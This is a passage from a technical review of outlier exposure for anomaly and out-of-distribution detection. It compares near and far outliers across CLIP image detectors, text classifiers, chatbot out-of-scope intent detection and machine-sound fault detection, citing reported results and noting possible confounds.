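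Park and colleagues attribute the advantage to distance, because the names lay closer to the normal data than the images did in a two-dimensional map of the features. Such maps distort distances, so this is weak evidence at best. They then designed three kinds of text to be near the normal data: words retrieved from the normal images, descriptions of the normal classes with the class names removed, and captions of the normal images. They filtered out words and captions that were too close. Captions lowered the FPR95 on the full ImageNet benchmark to 58.2%, compared with 73.8% for OE with real images. NegLabel's 25.4% on ImageNet suggests that both results are weak, though the test sets and networks may differ.

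Text may be most useful where suitable images are scarce. *RODEO* guides its image generator with text labels such as "broken screw". Training on random photographs barely helped detectors recognize damaged screws, but a phrase can describe the damage directly if someone can anticipate it.

### Recent work on tuning CLIP

Some newer methods try to avoid using outliers. Lu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *FA*, tune the text prompt that CLIP uses for each normal class and report notable improvements without any outside dataset. They argue that methods that learn about anomalies either generalise poorly or depend on large outlier collections.

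An untuned CLIP detector can switch to a new set of normal classes by changing a list of names, and fine-tuning it on outliers for one set could damage that ability. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) observes that current methods tend to overfit the classes used for tuning, and that researchers usually test a tuned model only on those classes. It therefore also tests each tuned model on normal classes absent from the tuning. The same test would be valuable for OE.

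## Do the same patterns hold for text and sound?

The same patterns mostly hold for text and sound. Unrelated sentences or recordings make good outliers when the anomalies are also unrelated to the normal data. They help much less when the anomalies resemble the normal data, such as an unfamiliar request or the sound of a worn machine part. As with photographs, a few hundred outliers can be enough to beat simple detectors. Surface differences seem to be an even bigger problem than they are for photographs, because every text collection has its own formatting and every recording carries traces of its microphone and room.

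### Wikipedia sentences as outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues tested OE on three text classifiers. One sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics (20 Newsgroups), one sorts questions into 50 types (TREC), and one sorts film reviews into positive and negative (SST). All three were small recurrent networks, a design that transformers have since replaced. After normal training, the researchers fine-tuned them for two epochs, using sentences from Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) as outliers.

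The table averages results over ten sets of anomalies, including emails, restaurant reviews and image captions. FPR90 is the share of normal texts falsely flagged when the detector catches 90% of the anomalies.

| Training classes | FPR90, baseline | FPR90, with OE | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
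| SST | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

The film-review classifier improved a great deal but remained the weakest. Like a cat-or-dog classifier, it has only two classes, so the ideal output for an outlier is also the right one for a lukewarm review. Its test anomalies also include film reviews from IMDB, although these are positive or negative like the training reviews. OE raised the AUROC on them from 54.3% to 85.9%. The classifier learned to be unsure about film reviews from another source, which is a success in this test but a failure under the label-based definition of OOD.

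The question classifier's near-perfect result may depend on a shortcut. All its normal texts are questions, while nearly all Wikipedia sentences are statements, so a network could satisfy the outlier loss by checking whether a text opens with a word such as "what" or "who". Once it gives all 50 question types equal probability for every Wikipedia sentence, further training on those sentences has no effect, even if the network hasn't learned to recognize unfamiliar content. The shortcut would also work on the test anomalies, which were mostly statements, but it would fail on a question that fits none of the 50 types.

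Formatting can provide similar shortcuts. WikiText-2 replaces rare words with a placeholder, and a network could learn to treat that placeholder as the sign of an outlier. Emails don't contain it, so this wouldn't help the network detect them, much as memorising a noise pattern didn't help image classifiers. Such cues may be why making the outlier text more like the training text helped, though Hendrycks and colleagues give no figures for the improvement.

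They also used OE on language models trained on newspaper text, and tested how well the models detected web text, such as blogs and emails, as outliers. For a model that reads one character at a time, they put the Wikipedia text used as training outliers in lower case and removed characters that the newspaper text lacks. AUROC rose from 77.5% to 86.3%, but FPR90 was still 89.4%. For a model that reads whole words, AUROC rose from 81.2% to 99.2% and FPR90 fell from 48.5% to 1.0%. They describe no such clean-up for the word-level model, so part of its larger gain might come from formatting that Wikipedia and web text share.

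Changing the source of the outliers made little difference in the one case they report. Replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg raised the AUROC of the film-review classifier from 89.3% to 90.1%. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues found that using a different pool of images changed the FPR95 of OE by 37 points. A single swap on one small classifier is weak evidence that text is less sensitive to the source of the outliers.

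### Requests that a chatbot can't handle

A chatbot usually sorts each message into one of a fixed list of intents, such as checking a balance or booking a flight, and it should notice when a message fits none of them. *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2021) compared near and far outliers for this task, using the language model BERT with an extra output class for outliers.

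Their main benchmark, CLINC150, has 150 intents and 1,200 questions that match none of them. They trained on a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents and treated requests from the remaining intents, plus the 1,200 questions, as anomalies. When they trained on 25% of the intents, about three quarters of the anomalies were ordinary requests from the remaining intents.

The far outliers were sentences from a pool of about half a million, taken from a question-answering dataset and from restaurant and film reviews. The near outliers were not sentences at all. The method takes the feature vectors $h_a$ and $h_b$ of two messages with different intents and mixes them:

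$$h_{out}=\theta h_a+(1-\theta)h_b$$

where θ is, for example, a random number between 0 and 1. The table gives the accuracy over all test messages, where an anomaly counts as correct if the system rejects it. Results are averages of ten runs.

| Outliers in training | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no way to reject | 19.8% | 38.8% | 57.4% |
| None, rejects by MSP | 66.6% | 68.6% | 73.4% |
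| None, rejects by local outlier factor | 76.5% | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Unrelated sentences | 37.6% | 48.6% | 69.6% |
| Mixed features | 82.0% | 83.1% | 84.2% |
| Both | 88.4% | 88.3% | 88.1% |

(The local outlier factor flags a message that lies in a much sparser region of feature space than its neighbours do.)

Zhan and colleagues measure the benefit of outliers against the system in the first row, but it can't reject any messages, so its accuracy is roughly the share of test messages with known intents. Training on unrelated sentences alone gave worse results than MSP at every setting. Restaurant reviews contain little information about the difference between two everyday requests, just as random web photographs didn't help to separate bird species. But adding unrelated sentences to the near outliers raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points.

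The synthetic near outliers did far better than real sentences, whereas on CIFAR, synthetic feature vectors from VOS did much worse than real photographs. The results probably differ because most CIFAR tests use anomalies that are far from the training classes, such as house numbers, textures and scenes.

The advantage over the best detector trained without outliers also shrinks from about 12 points to 2 as the system learns more intents. A classifier that has to separate many similar requests may already learn most of the distinctions it would learn from near outliers.

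#### How many, and in what proportion

As Zhan and colleagues added mixed features, accuracy rose quickly at first and then slowly. A few dozen unrelated sentences were enough to clearly improve on the system that rejects nothing. On a dataset of banking requests, they used batches of 100 normal messages and 100 unrelated sentences and raised the number of mixed features from 0 to 5,000. Accuracy was similar over a wide range but dropped significantly at 5,000.

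They suggest that some mixtures fall inside the known intents. This can happen, since if θ is uniform between 0 and 1, a tenth of the mixtures take at least 95% from one message, yet training labels them all as outliers. But that proportion is the same with 400 mixtures as with 5,000, so the balance of the loss is a likelier cause of the drop. The method averages one loss over the whole batch, and normal messages make up 17% of the batch with 400 mixtures but 2% with 5,000. Standard OE avoids this problem because λ fixes the weight of the outliers, however many there are.

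The source of the unrelated sentences hardly mattered. Replacing the half-million mixed sentences with about 9,000 banking requests or 12,000 programming questions changed accuracy by less than one point. All these runs also included the near outliers, which accounted for most of the effect, so the comparison can't show much about the far ones.

Later systems kept both kinds of outlier. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) varies θ so that training includes hard, medium and easy mixtures. *DROID* (2025) tried between 50 and 4,000 unrelated sentences and between 50 and 16,000 mixtures, and typically settled on equal numbers of each. Zhan and colleagues used four mixtures for every unrelated sentence, so there is no agreed ratio.

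### Other machines as outliers

Detecting a faulty machine by its sound is more like inspecting factory products than recognising unfamiliar objects, because a worn pump still sounds mostly like a pump. Random photographs barely helped detectors find defects in those products. Researchers working on sound have better outliers available in recordings of other machines working normally.

In *Anomalous Sound Detection as a Simple Binary Classification Problem*, Primus, Haunschmid and colleagues (2020) compared six outlier sets that differ in recording conditions and in similarity to the normal sounds. Their data covers 41 machines of six types: fans, pumps, sliders, valves, toy cars and toy conveyors. The toys come from a separate collection with its own recording equipment. For each machine, they trained a binary classifier to separate its normal sounds from the outliers. They compared this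 classifier with two detectors trained only on normal sounds, an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce normal sounds and should reproduce others badly) and a density estimator.

| Outliers | Recording conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other machines of the same type | Same | Clearly better than the detectors without outliers |
| Machines of other types | Same | Much weaker for sliders, toy cars and valves |
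| Both of these | Same | Clearly better than the detectors without outliers |
| Machines from the other collection | Different | Considerably worse, except for toy conveyors |
| City scenes | Different, varied | Better for fans, pumps and toy conveyors only |
| AudioSet (speech, animals, music) | Different, varied | Better for four types, worse for toy cars and valves |

Machines from the other collection made poor outliers, even though a valve is closer in subject to a toy car than music is. The recording equipment probably explains this. If all the outliers come from one set of microphones and all the normal sounds from another, the classifier can tell them apart by the equipment instead of the machine sounds. AudioSet clips come from many settings, so no single recording characteristic distinguishes them from the normal sounds. Primus and colleagues recommend outliers with similar sounds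 and matching recording conditions, or a varied collection if these are not available.

They also varied the number of outliers from 4 to 16,392, drawing them at random from all the machines with matching recordings. On average, 128 outliers were enough to beat the autoencoder and 512 to beat the density estimator, though not for toy conveyors. Training used about 100,000 outlier samples in total, so each recording in a set of 128 appeared roughly 800 times. These numbers are close to the few hundred photographs that sufficed on ImageNet-30, but those photographs were random, whereas some of these recordings came from nearly identical machines. The autoencoder and density estimator were also fairly simple detectors.

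#### Near and far recordings together

*Improvement of Serial Approach to Anomalous Sound Detection* (2022) starts from the observation that OE works badly when outliers are too similar to the normal data or too different from it. It therefore trains one network on two tasks. The first is to identify which product of a given machine type made a sound, so each product's sounds serve as near outliers for the others. The second is to separate that machine type from all others, which serve as far outliers. A separate model of each product's normal features then gives the anomaly score.

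The average score was 62.8% with the first task alone and 69.4% with both. This score combines AUROC with a version that covers only low false-alarm rates. Six of the seven machine types improved, and fans did slightly worse. The far outliers therefore added something that the near ones lacked, as in the chatbot experiments.

*Serial-OE* (Kuroyanagi, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar design on the same recordings Primus and colleagues used. The average score, here the mean of the two versions of AUROC, was 93.5% with both near and far outliers, 91.5% with near outliers only and 74.1% with far outliers only. The last figure exaggerates the gap because that run also modelled normal sounds for each machine type instead of each individual machine.

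Mixing recordings helped more than the far outliers did, since removing the mixing lowered the score from 93.5% to 88.7%. Two overlaid photographs look unnatural, but a recording of a fan with another noise in the background may be normal. The method therefore trains the network to estimate how much of the target machine a mixture contains. This resembles the graded targets of MixOE, which also improved detection of near anomalies in images.

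Real faults were the most useful outliers. Adding one ten-second recording of a fault for each machine raised the score by about 2.4%, slightly more than the gain from the second task, which used roughly 34,000 recordings of other machine types. But each machine type has only three or four kinds of fault, so a training fault probably resembles many of the test faults. The experiment is closer to Fort and colleagues' test, which used a few images of each anomaly class, than to ordinary OE. Faulty recordings lower the score if they go unnoticed among the normal ones. With about eight of them per 1,000 normal recordings, the method only matched an earlier one that it had beaten by four points.

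#### Choosing similar sounds from a large pool

In many factories, all the machines are the same model, so there are no similar models to use as outliers. Kuroyanagi, Fujimura and colleagues (*Improving Anomalous Sound Detection through Pseudo-anomalous Set Selection and Pseudo-label Utilization*, 2025) looked for substitutes among 1.8 million AudioSet clips. They first trained a detector on normal machine sounds, then kept the clips that scored as no more anomalous than its training data, up to 1,000 for each machine type. They treated these clips as additional classes for the network to tell apart, instead of a single group of outliers.

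When the recordings had no labels for a machine's settings, the added clips improved the average AUROC over six test sets by only about one point, while clustering the normal recordings into finer groups improved it by about three. The added clips helped more when AudioSet contained more similar sounds. Machine types that reached the 500-clip limit gained between 2.3 and 5.2 points in the three years of test data, while those with fewer similar clips gained one point or less. The two groups contain different machines, so other differences between them may contribute.

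The clips brought no significant gain on the 2022 data when the network was also trained with labels separating similar machines. Kuroyanagi and colleagues argue that those recordings already included enough similar sounds. Training on classes that resemble one another can apparently provide some of the same benefit as near outliers, which may also be why near outliers helped so little when the chatbot was trained on 75% of its intents.
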